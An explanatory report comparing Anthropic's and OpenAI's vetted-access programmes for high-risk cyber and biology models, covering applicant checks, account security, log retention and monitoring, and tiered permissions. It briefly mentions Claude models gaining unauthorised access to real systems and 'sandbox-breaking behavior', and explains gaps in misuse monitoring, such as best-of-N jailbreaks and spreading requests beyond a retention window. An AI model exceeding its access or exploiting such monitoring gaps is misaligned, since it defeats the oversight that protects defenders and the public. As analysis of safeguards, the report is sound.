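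A purchase or contract does not guarantee access to either tier, so OpenAI can refuse even large customers. It has a commercial reason to approve them, because it sells the models as well as vetting the buyers, and outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses one.

The OpenAI guide does not list accepted documents, as Anthropic does, and gives no target time for a decision. This gives OpenAI more room to approve an unusual applicant with good reasons for needing access. But applicants have less idea of what to prepare, and it is harder to check whether OpenAI treats similar applicants alike.

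### A five-person testing firm applies to both

A hypothetical penetration testing firm has five employees and has been in business for three years. Two of its testers have recognised certifications, but the firm has no accreditation and has never been credited with a CVE. It wants to use the models in tests for clients.

At Anthropic, the firm first needs an Enterprise or API account, because a Team plan would restrict it to Defense Access. Its administrator completes the business check and attests to the security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks and company-controlled devices. The firm has no accreditation, so it must send all four items on the small-firm list. If it had one recent CVE credit in its own name for finding a software flaw, it could send that instead.

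If all goes well, the firm gets Defense Access within about two days and Red Team Access after two weeks or more. Both tiers cover only work on the firm's own systems and independent bug hunting. For client work, which is how it earns its living, the firm needs approval as a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and the client receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed. To apply, the firm explains how the service runs and what clients receive, names a security contact, and gives the name and title of the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm can apply once it has any tier, so this review may overlap with the one for Red Team Access. If the firm starts client work before approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

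The firm would apply to OpenAI as an enterprise for Daybreak Red. It would describe its skills and the tests it carries out, but there is no published list of what proof to provide. If OpenAI refused, the firm's testers could not get Red by applying individually, because individuals can request only Blue.

OpenAI's position on client work is less clear. OpenAI lets approved users test someone else's systems with explicit permission, as in an ordinary penetration test. But it also restricts Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to outside customers or customer-facing workflows. It directs applicants who want those uses to a separate partner programme. The most natural reading is that a firm's staff may test a client's systems but may not give the client access to the model. A cautious firm would ask OpenAI to confirm this before the first job.

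The firm has a reasonable chance of approval at each company. Anthropic requires more paperwork, but the firm can estimate its chance before applying. OpenAI may require only one approval for the same work, but its decision is harder to predict.

### Vetting for biology

Approval for cybersecurity does not carry over to biology. Anthropic's cyber tiers change only the cyber safeguards, so a security company with Specialized Access is still subject to the ordinary restrictions on biological questions. Researchers who need those restrictions relaxed have to go through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

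In early September, when the scheme was still an invitation-only beta, the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs wrote that Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* offered life-sciences and security organisations a form to register interest. By November, both life scientists and security teams could apply.

Fewer researchers may now need this access, because an August update to Anthropic's classifiers cut the share of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to IntuitionLabs. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including some in virology and toxicology, still went to the weaker model. Anthropic advised against relying on the public Fable models for professional biology research and drug development.

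OpenAI has published more about its biology vetting and has created several schemes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company and had to request an application from their account representative. OpenAI reviewed each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still blocked help with weapons.

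OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* applies to the company's general models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. Their research must also fit their institution's mission. The form also covers policies for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

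OpenAI first offered its specialised biology models, GPT-Rosalind, to large and well-known institutions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the qualified customers in April. OpenAI's *Request access* lists the criteria for the research preview as legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong governance, and tight control over who can use the model. The person applying also had to pass a government ID check.

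GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as the tier for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research as the tier for frontier biology. An organisation must pass another review to move from Discovery to Research. An authorised member can apply, but after approval a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation.

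At US universities that have no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, a lab's principal investigator or a designated lead can apply for access through an academic plan. One lab's approval does not cover other people at the university just because they have a university email address. Anthropic also relies on lab heads for its team plan for scientists, which is separate from the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company verifies a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add the lab's researchers.

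Vetting in biology focuses on the institution, whereas in cybersecurity an individual can qualify for the lowest tier with an ID and a description of their work. This difference is reasonable because the owner of a computer system can make a test attack legitimate by consenting to it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a more dangerous pathogen might infect. Institutional oversight is the nearest substitute for that consent. However, a capable biologist without an institution has no obvious way into OpenAI's biology research tier or GPT-Rosalind, because both are for organisations.

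### What the checks can establish

An identity check establishes that an applicant is a particular person or a registered business, but it does not show what the applicant plans to do with an exploit. Anthropic says it uses verification data only "to confirm who you are".

Knowing a customer's identity still helps security somewhat. A customer banned for misuse will find it harder to return under another name, and an attacker who depends on anonymity may not apply. The developer can also hold an identified customer responsible. OpenAI's biology terms treat a false statement on the form as a material breach of contract and require most customers to cover third-party claims arising from use that violates the terms. These terms should deter a university or drug company more than a criminal with few assets.

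The checks work less well against someone with a genuine identity, a clean record and bad intentions. Evidence of skill, such as a certificate in offensive security, does not solve this problem because a competent criminal can also break into systems. A certificate may show that its holder has a career to lose, but a patient, well-funded group could still set up a real company, hire certified testers and meet every requirement on the small-firm list.

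A developer also can't learn much from a customer's promise that every test is authorised. The promise describes how a team usually works, and an employee can break it at any time. An approved account can also change hands through theft or a sale of the business. OpenAI tries to address sales by requiring biology customers to report material changes to the information on their form. In all these cases, the developer has to catch misuse after approval by monitoring what customers do.

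Vetting is therefore better at keeping out opportunists than at stopping insiders or well-resourced attackers. Neither company's guide to its cyber programme gives the number of applicants approved, refused or later removed for misuse. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how often the checks wrongly admit or reject applicants.

### Accreditation and established firms

Anthropic's rules somewhat favour established firms. A testing firm needs to supply only one item if it has an accreditation, full membership of the Forum, a recent CVE credit or the right to assign CVEs. Otherwise it must supply four. A firm that has none of these credentials and is only six months old cannot meet the standard for Red Team Access, however good its testers are. An in-house team at a listed company may already have a suitable annual report, while a smaller employer may have to pay for a certificate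 or run a bounty for a year.

The option to use a CVE credit offsets much of this, because a small firm can earn one by finding a single flaw, without paying for membership or passing an audit. But the credit must be in the firm's name, so a new company may be unable to use credits for flaws its founder reported personally.

Anthropic also has a practical reason to prefer accreditation. A reviewer can look up a registry entry in minutes, and the applicant cannot easily fake it. A redacted test report takes longer to judge, and the redactions may hide the details a reviewer needs to confirm it. Asking for more evidence makes sense when each piece is weaker, but the extra work falls on the firms with the fewest people to do it. Approval therefore depends partly on how much paperwork a business has accumulated.

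OpenAI has not tied Daybreak to a fixed list of credentials, which could make selection fairer to small firms or let reviewers favour companies whose names they recognise. OpenAI's published criteria are too general to show which happens in practice.

### After a refusal

Technical mistakes are the easiest to correct. If Persona rejects a blurry photo or an unreadable document, the applicant can try again with a better picture or another ID, and can contact Anthropic if the attempts run out. People who think Anthropic has wrongly banned their account can appeal through a separate form.

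A refusal from the Cyber Verification Program is harder to contest. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. In the meantime, they keep access to the public models and any lower tier they have received. Reapplying is a quick remedy for a firm that left out a document, but it helps less if the firm sent everything and was wrongly refused, because the guide doesn't provide for an independent review of the original application.

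For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI tells applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and contact its support team if the next step is unclear. It warns that applying again does not guarantee approval. In its Daybreak guide, OpenAI explains how to report a defensive request that the safeguards blocked by mistake, but does not describe how to appeal a rejected application.

Applicants have some choice, because a firm that one developer refuses may satisfy the other. A hospital or bank without access can also hire a testing firm that is approved for client work. A testing firm that is wrongly refused may compete with the approved firm, so it could lose clients as well as access to the model.

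## Security conditions, monitoring and withdrawal of access

An attacker who steals a login from an approved customer, such as a bank, can use a restricted model with reduced safeguards and never face the identity check. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore set conditions for how customers protect their accounts. They also monitor use after approval and can reduce or end a customer's access.

### Logins and hardware keys

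Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a six-digit code from a phone. The code stops an attacker who has only the password, but an attacker can get around it by building a convincing copy of the login page. When the victim types the password and the code into the copy, the attacker's software enters both on the real site before the code expires.

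With phishing-resistant MFA, the user types nothing that a fake site could steal. When a user enrols, their device creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the service. At each login, the service sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the site the user is visiting, and the device signs both with the private key. The service checks the signature with the public key. A signature made on a fake site would fail on the real one because the addresses differ, even if the user never notices the fake. This kind of credential is called a passkey.

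Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through an online account, and an attacker who takes over that account may get the passkeys too. A hardware key avoids this by holding the private key in a chip that does not export it. OpenAI requires individuals in its cyber programme to use this kind of key. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body for login standards, says in *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* that a credential nobody can phish, copy or synchronise makes a compromised account harder to create, validate and resell. Approved accounts are worth money, and a member could sell the same password to many buyers but could send a hardware key to only one of them.

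OpenAI returns members who do not comply to the standard level of model access, though they can still use ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Yubico, which makes the keys and so has a commercial interest in the rule, advertises a discounted two-key pack for OpenAI account holders in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*.

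Anthropic requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA) in its two upper tiers but does not specify a hardware key in its guide. For Defense Access, it accepts any form of MFA until 15 December 2026 and only phishing-resistant MFA after that.

Even a hardware key protects only the login. Afterwards, the site gives the browser a session token so the user does not have to log in again for every page. Malware on the user's computer can copy that token, which lets an attacker continue the session on another machine. Preventing this requires control over the user's computer, which Anthropic asks for only in the upper tiers.

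### API keys and their replacement

A program that calls a model usually proves its identity with an API key, a long secret string that a developer copies into the program's settings. Anyone who has the key can use it from any computer. Keys often end up in shared code, in log files and on old laptops, and MFA does not protect them because the program never uses the login page.

One remedy is to make keys expire. If a key lasts seven days and a thief takes it at a random moment, it has three and a half days left on average. Expiry stops someone who buys a list of old leaked keys, but three and a half days is ample time for an attacker whose model can build an exploit in an hour.

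Anthropic is therefore replacing keys with workload identity federation, where a "workload" is a program running on a server. The customer already has an identity provider, a service that vouches for its staff and programs. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains the exchange:

1. The identity provider gives the program a signed statement of who it is.
2. The program presents the statement to Anthropic.
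3. Anthropic checks it against rules that the customer has set in advance.
4. Anthropic returns an access token that belongs to one service account and expires within minutes.

Workload identity federation leaves the developer with no lasting secret to store or leak. It works with any identity provider that follows the OpenID Connect standard. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced its general availability on 17 June, which gave customers about six months to switch before the December deadline.

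Anthropic warns that federation is only as secure as the identity provider, because an attacker who controls the provider can sign any number of valid statements. Federation makes stolen tokens nearly useless, but an attacker who still controls the customer's server can keep requesting new ones. Anthropic advises customers to combine federation with their provider's own controls, such as audit logs.

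Anthropic gives two different rules on API keys for the upper tiers. Its list of security controls has customers attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but its instructions for Claude Console, the website where API customers manage their accounts, require keys to be turned off for the same tiers. The two rules can't both apply to the same workspace. Most likely, the seven-day rule is a minimum for keys the organisation uses elsewhere, while the Console rule covers the workspaces that get reduced safeguards, though Anthropic may also have left an older rule in the list. Either way, a Console workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements, so a Red Team applicant should plan to work without keys from the start.

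### Devices, networks and staff

The upper tiers add conditions beyond the login. Company-domain accounts stop employees from keeping access after they leave. If a tester registers with a personal email address, the employer may have no way to close the account.

An organisation that controls the devices its staff use can install updates, remove risky software and wipe a lost laptop. In Specialized Access, the organisation must also manage the devices centrally and run malware protection on them, which guards against the theft of session tokens.

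Outbound network controls limit which outside systems a customer's machines can contact. They can stop malware from sending stolen exploits out of the network. They can also stop an AI agent from attacking the wrong target during a test. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* links to the company's July report of three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These controls are awkward for penetration testers, whose job is to connect to other people's systems. A firm would have to open a route to each client's network before a test and close it afterwards.

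Background checks are meant to reduce the risk from insiders. They may turn up a fraud conviction, but they cannot identify someone who has never been caught or who turns against the employer later. Anthropic's guide does not specify what a check has to cover.

Single sign-on, which only Specialized Access requires, gives staff one central login for all the company's services. If an employee leaves or has a password stolen, the company can disable one account instead of tracking down a dozen. But an attacker who takes over the central login can reach everything behind it, so that login needs strong MFA.

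Customers can also restrict access by network address. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes an Enterprise plan option in which Anthropic checks the source address of every authenticated request and blocks any from outside an approved list. This would stop someone from using a stolen session token at an unlisted address, but not an attacker working through a compromised machine in the customer's office. Anthropic does not include allowlists among the controls that customers must attest to.

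The requirements build up as follows:

| Control | Defense Access until 15 December 2026 | Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Any kind | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys in Claude Console | Must expire within seven days | Not allowed | Off | Off |
| Company-domain accounts | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
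| Organisation-controlled devices | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Outbound network controls | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Background checks | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Single sign-on | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

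From 15 December, the tiers will have almost the same rules for logins and keys. Defense Access and Red Team Access will differ in how much control the organisation has over its staff and equipment. Some older customers are outside this scheme for now, because Anthropic let existing members keep their access under their existing terms and security requirements when it introduced the tiers.

### Attestation, enforcement and audit

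Customers attest, or formally state, that these controls are in place, but Anthropic's software can confirm only some of them. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, each workspace has a panel that flags unmet requirements and explains how to fix them. The software can check whether a workspace allows API keys, when the keys expire and how many people hold seats, and it can reject an expired token. It has no comparable way to verify that a tester passed a background check or that the firm owns the tester's laptop.

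How well Anthropic can verify multi-factor authentication (MFA) depends on how the user logs in. Anthropic can see how a user logs in directly to its site, but with single sign-on the user logs in through the customer's identity provider, and Anthropic may learn only that the provider accepted the user.

Anthropic's guide describes no audit of the attested controls. An in-house red team may send an auditor's report with its application, but the report need not mention the laptops and networks from which the team will use Mythos. For managed services, Anthropic also asks the firm to confirm six security commitments. The company officer who signs off is answerable for the statement, but Anthropic still has to trust that it is true.

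Attestation has some value because a firm that lies risks losing access, and a careless firm may discover a gap while completing the form. But most security failures are honest mistakes. A company may sincerely attest that it manages every laptop when it has forgotten one that an attacker later finds. The rules on keys are more dependable because software enforces them continuously, and they cover one of the easiest things to steal remotely.

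### Confining access within a customer

On most products, Anthropic issues a grant to the approved organisation, but the grant has no effect for staff until an administrator attaches it to a particular part of the account.

In Claude Console, that part is a workspace, a separate area with its own members and credentials. The administrator cannot attach a cyber grant to the default workspace, so they must create or choose another one, add the approved users and switch the grant on. Requests from other workspaces do not get the reduced safeguards. On Enterprise plans, the administrator attaches the grant to a custom role, because the built-in roles do not qualify. Customers of Google Cloud's Agent Platform must link each project separately and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and server location they use. Team plans cannot be divided in this way.

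Limiting a grant to the workspace that needs it reduces the number of accounts worth stealing. Suppose a company has 2,000 developers and 20 penetration testers. If the grant covers only the testers' workspace, an attacker who tricks a developer into giving up a login gets an account without access to the restricted model. If the grant covers everyone, any of the 2,020 logins would give the attacker access.

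Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. It recommends Specialized Access only for the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and no grant for employees who do no security work.

### Thirty days of prompts and answers

Account security does not stop an approved user from misusing the model. To catch such misuse, Anthropic relies on the 30-day record of prompts and answers that it introduced with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some organisations are exempt from this record.

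Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why screening one request at a time is not enough. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that discards each request after checking it would treat the attempts as unrelated. If the requests are retained, monitoring software can find 300 nearly identical prompts from one account. An espionage or extortion campaign may be even harder to recognise, because the attackers can divide the work into requests that each look harmless.

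By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. Automated systems check them for signs of harm, and when they flag a conversation, one of a small set of approved reviewers can open it. A log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Human review is especially useful in a programme for security professionals, whose legitimate work often triggers automated flags. A reviewer can compare the flagged conversation with the work the customer described in its application, but cannot always tell from the prompts alone whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

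Monitoring lets Anthropic see what a customer asks for and receives, but not what happens to an exploit after the customer copies it elsewhere. An attacker could also spread requests over several months, so that the early ones are no longer on record when the later ones arrive.

### The conflict with zero data retention

Many companies had arranged for zero data retention before Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see confidential client records, privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. A supplier that stores such data becomes another company they have to audit and disclose to their own customers. Security teams' prompts may also describe unpatched flaws, so a log of those prompts would be valuable to an attacker.

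Anthropic at first excluded organisations with zero data retention from the Cyber Verification Program, according to an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*. API customers can now accept 30-day retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. This suits a bank that wants to test low-risk software with Mythos, but not one whose test involves confidential data.

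On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Logs stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but cloud providers bill customers for storing and moving the data.

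*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service ask where and for how long the provider stores it, and what the provider does with it. Under the new arrangement, the data can stay in the customer's cloud and Anthropic's software can analyse it without an Anthropic employee reading it. Anthropic did not give the length of the moving window in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape it.

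The arrangement should work well against stolen credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, because a dishonest firm would receive the warnings about its own conduct. So might a security manager who is misusing the model. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement what happens if a customer ignores a warning. Honest customers also take on extra work, because they now have to staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

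OpenAI's counterpart is called Private Safety Processing. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's in August, a month before Anthropic did. Both companies wanted to look for misuse across many requests, but some of their largest potential customers could not let them keep the requests.

Anthropic is introducing its safeguards in phases, and its current guide still describes general availability as yet to come. Until then, organisations with an exemption from data retention can use every model in the Cyber Verification Program with zero retention for internal work. Anthropic can still check each of their requests, but it has no record it could search for patterns across them. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic cited the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as one reason for keeping data. The exempt customers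 may be unlikely to carry out attacks themselves, but a thief who got into one of their accounts would have reduced safeguards and be monitored less than a freelance researcher. Anthropic evidently accepted that risk for a few months so that regulated companies could use its models.

### Why Amazon Bedrock customers had to wait

The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from several developers, does not yet support this review, which created a related obstacle for its customers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* identifies Amazon, not Anthropic, as the company that processes customer data on Bedrock.

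Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already had an exemption from data retention. This has the slightly odd effect of excluding Bedrock customers who are willing to let Anthropic review their flagged conversations. Anthropic plans to admit Bedrock customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards once these are available, since the customer's own staff would then review the flagged conversations.

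An Amazon customer without an exemption can instead use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that offers all three tiers. Anthropic handles the retained data there itself, as it does for direct customers. However, a company that has built its systems around Bedrock would have to set up and secure a second service.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Access can stop without any misuse. If a user's single sign-on session ends or a program's federated token expires, Anthropic's API returns an error until the session or token is renewed. If an administrator changes a setting and a workspace no longer meets a requirement, it becomes inactive.

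The bluntest of these rules is the user limit in the upper tiers. Anthropic counts every administrator of the organisation towards the limit, presumably because administrators could give themselves access. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. For example, a company with 22 approved testers in Specialized Access and three administrators who do no testing has filled its 25 seats. If it appoints a fourth administrator for an unrelated reason, all 22 testers lose access until someone is removed from the count.

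Suspending everyone gives administrators a strong reason to correct the number of users quickly, and it avoids a dispute over which user exceeded the limit. The rule would be dangerous in an emergency, but Defense Access, the tier for responding to break-ins, has no default limit on users. Anthropic could reduce the remaining risk by refusing the extra seat before it takes effect.

Anthropic may also choose to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. For example, it could remove a firm's permission to develop exploits but leave it with Defense Access. In its guide, Anthropic promises no notice period and describes no way to appeal the loss of a grant. Acting without notice is reasonable, because a warning would give an attacker time to collect more exploits. That reason does not apply to an appeal afterwards,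 which a wrongly suspended defender would need quickly.

OpenAI's rule on hardware keys is more predictable than withdrawal for misuse. A member without a key returns to standard access and knows why and how to fix it. Misuse is harder to define in advance, so some discretion is unavoidable, but a customer who may lose a tool without explanation has good reason to keep an alternative ready.

Withdrawal also depends on the developer finding out about the misuse. Under Anthropic's ordinary retention rules, an automated flag can lead to human review and then a decision about the customer's access. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with fully automated review, the flag goes to the customer. Unless Anthropic also acts on the pattern of flags, its power to withdraw access will be weakest for the customers who choose the most privacy.

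### The burden on small defenders

Sebastian van de Meer (2026), who writes a German technology blog, reports in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that Anthropic's safeguards stopped an answer from Opus 5.5 in the middle of a session and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user has never seen can trigger them. Van de Meer applied to the program as an individual in September, before the three tiers existed, and completed the process the same day. This is only one case, and the security conditions have since become stricter, but it suggests that the identity check need not be much of an obstacle.

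The December rules should add little work for an individual. Someone who uses Claude through its website or app needs a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, which most recent phones and laptops can create for free. A researcher who works with the API at a keyboard can log in through a command from Anthropic, without handling a key. Only programs that run unattended need federation, which takes some technical skill to set up. These requirements take little effort for the protection they give, because phishing and leaked keys are among the easiest ways to take over an account remotely.

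The requirements for Red Team Access are harder for a small business to meet. The five-person testing firm from the previous section would need company laptops, background checks, a way to limit outbound connections and an identity provider for its programs. A bank's in-house team probably has all of these already. For the small firm, the laptops and checks are mostly a one-off expense, but the network limits create work with every new client.

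A lower standard for small firms would be a mistake, because attackers will look for the easier target, and breaking into a small firm gives them the same permissions as breaking into a bank. But the unaudited conditions are unfair to honest firms, which pay for background checks and device management that dishonest firms can falsely claim to have. Anthropic could correct some of this by inspecting a random sample of customers, or by offering small firms a ready-made environment in which it controls the network and can verify the settings.

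Large customers also have an advantage in privacy. A large bank may have an exemption from data retention, or the staff to investigate its own alerts. Anthropic's wording limits the exemption to internal use. A bank could therefore use Mythos on its own systems without Anthropic keeping a record, while a small testing firm it hires would have to accept 30 days of retention for the same work. If the bank's rules forbid retention, the firm loses the job or does it without Mythos.

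## What approved customers receive

Anthropic mostly gives approved customers the model the public already uses, with fewer safeguards around it. OpenAI also offers approved organisations separate models it has trained to refuse less. Many more organisations never prompt a restricted model themselves and receive only its findings or patches, through a security product or a firm they hire.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

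The latest versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are still one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. If a user of the Claude app asks Fable to write an exploit, for example, the following should happen:

1. A classifier flags the request, and Fable does not answer. If the classifier reacts only to the answer, Fable stops partway through.
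2. The app sends the same request to an older or weaker model, a step Anthropic calls fallback. Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for biology and chemistry.
3. The app tells the user about the switch and labels the new answer with the name of the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse. Users who would rather rephrase a request than get a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

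Programs that call Fable through the API do not switch models automatically. They receive a response marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber". If a developer sets up a chain of fallback models, a refusal means that every model in the chain declined, according to Anthropic's billing guide.

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards covered requests about developing large language models. Users got no notice when it intervened, so they could not distinguish its effects from an ordinary poor answer. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded Anthropic's announcement that it would make these interventions visible. The company said it had chosen invisible safeguards so that it could release the model quickly with few false alarms, and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

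In June, Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on, the reverse of its arrangement for cyber access.

For work outside the restricted fields, approval adds very little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The difference can be much larger where the safeguards intervene often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5 in which the safeguards lowered its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that went to Opus 4.8.

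Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 published vulnerabilities to see how many they could find again. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. So when Anthropic opened its three tiers in October with both models, customers gained at least as much on this test from the reduced safeguards on Opus as from access to Mythos. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 has since reached 89.6%. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, the models' training data may have included some of them, so the scores may overstate the models' ability to find new ones.

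### The work each tier permits

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish:

- Benign work includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to break-ins and taking malicious software apart to study it. The classifiers should let this through.
- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly reachable systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows much of it but still blocks a large fraction.
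- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, developing exploits and moving from one compromised machine to the next. It also includes finding flaws that no other widely available model can find. Anthropic blocks it for the public.
- Prohibited work includes ransomware, sabotage of physical equipment, malicious software, and methods of hiding from security tools. Anthropic considers these far more useful to attackers than to defenders and blocks them all.

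The high-risk category is the main reason to have a trusted access programme, because a classifier cannot detect whether a system's owner has agreed to a test.

Anthropic also changes which vulnerability searches it blocks as competitors improve. If only Fable can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search. Once many models can find it, blocking Fable protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. This helps explain how Anthropic could open searches of source code to all Fable 5.1 users in September.

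Approval then opens further kinds of work. The two companies divide it in similar ways, as Anthropic and OpenAI set out in their current guides:

| Level of access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching, general defence |
| Defensive tier | Defense Access: responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, writing detection rules, checking flaws | Daybreak Blue: much the same, plus checking that patches work |
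| Offensive tier | Red Team Access: authorised penetration tests, imitating known attackers, building attack tools and exploits | Daybreak Red: advanced authorised tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Critical systems | Specialized Access: authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | No separate tier |

Anthropic forbids some requests in every tier, such as those for mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids otherwise allowed requests if the user states a malicious purpose. The list of forbidden requests for Fable adds attack tools and ways of evading detection. Red teams need both to imitate real attackers, so approval presumably lifts some of the restrictions that apply to the public.

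The prohibition on physical damage applies even to Specialized Access. A team may use Mythos to look for a way into a power company's control system, but not to destroy a turbine, even to prove that an attacker could.

OpenAI's policy against cyber abuse depends more on authorisation than Anthropic's does. It forbids dual-use work that has a malicious purpose, is unauthorised or exceeds its authorisation. A company that overloaded its own website as a test would break Anthropic's rule, but OpenAI's wording could allow the test if the company had authorised it.

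### Models trained to refuse less

Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant of Sol, to refuse fewer high-risk requests and to do better at specialised tasks such as combining several exploits.

To measure the change in refusals, OpenAI built an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, getting past a login and gaining higher privileges on a machine. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level and counted how often the model completed the request.

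| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused almost every request. Blue access would have given an exploit developer almost no extra help with these requests. But OpenAI chose the kind of requests it reserves for Red, so the test shows little about how useful Blue is to someone investigating a break-in.

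The test measures a model's willingness to complete requests, but customers also need the results to work. A model can complete a request with an exploit that does not work. The score also doesn't measure whether the model distinguishes honest users from criminals, since a model that obeyed everyone would score 100%. A score of 95% means few interruptions for a vetted tester, but also for a thief using the tester's account. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests or its rules for deciding when a model had completed one, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

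GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage in skill was much less consistent. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging how serious they were. On two other tests it did no better:

- OpenAI gave the models a software project with a known vulnerability and graded the flaws they found, their proofs of concept and their written reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports.
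- ExploitBench asks a model to develop a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into a full exploit. It leaves more of the browser's defences on than ExploitGym does and gives the model less information. Sol with Blue access performed best within the standard limit of 300 turns. Doubling the limit narrowed the gap.

Sol could develop a difficult exploit in one test but refused nearly all the advanced requests in another. The extra training seems to have changed the model's willingness to carry out such requests more than its ability to do so. A team that mostly writes vulnerability reports might even get better results from Sol.

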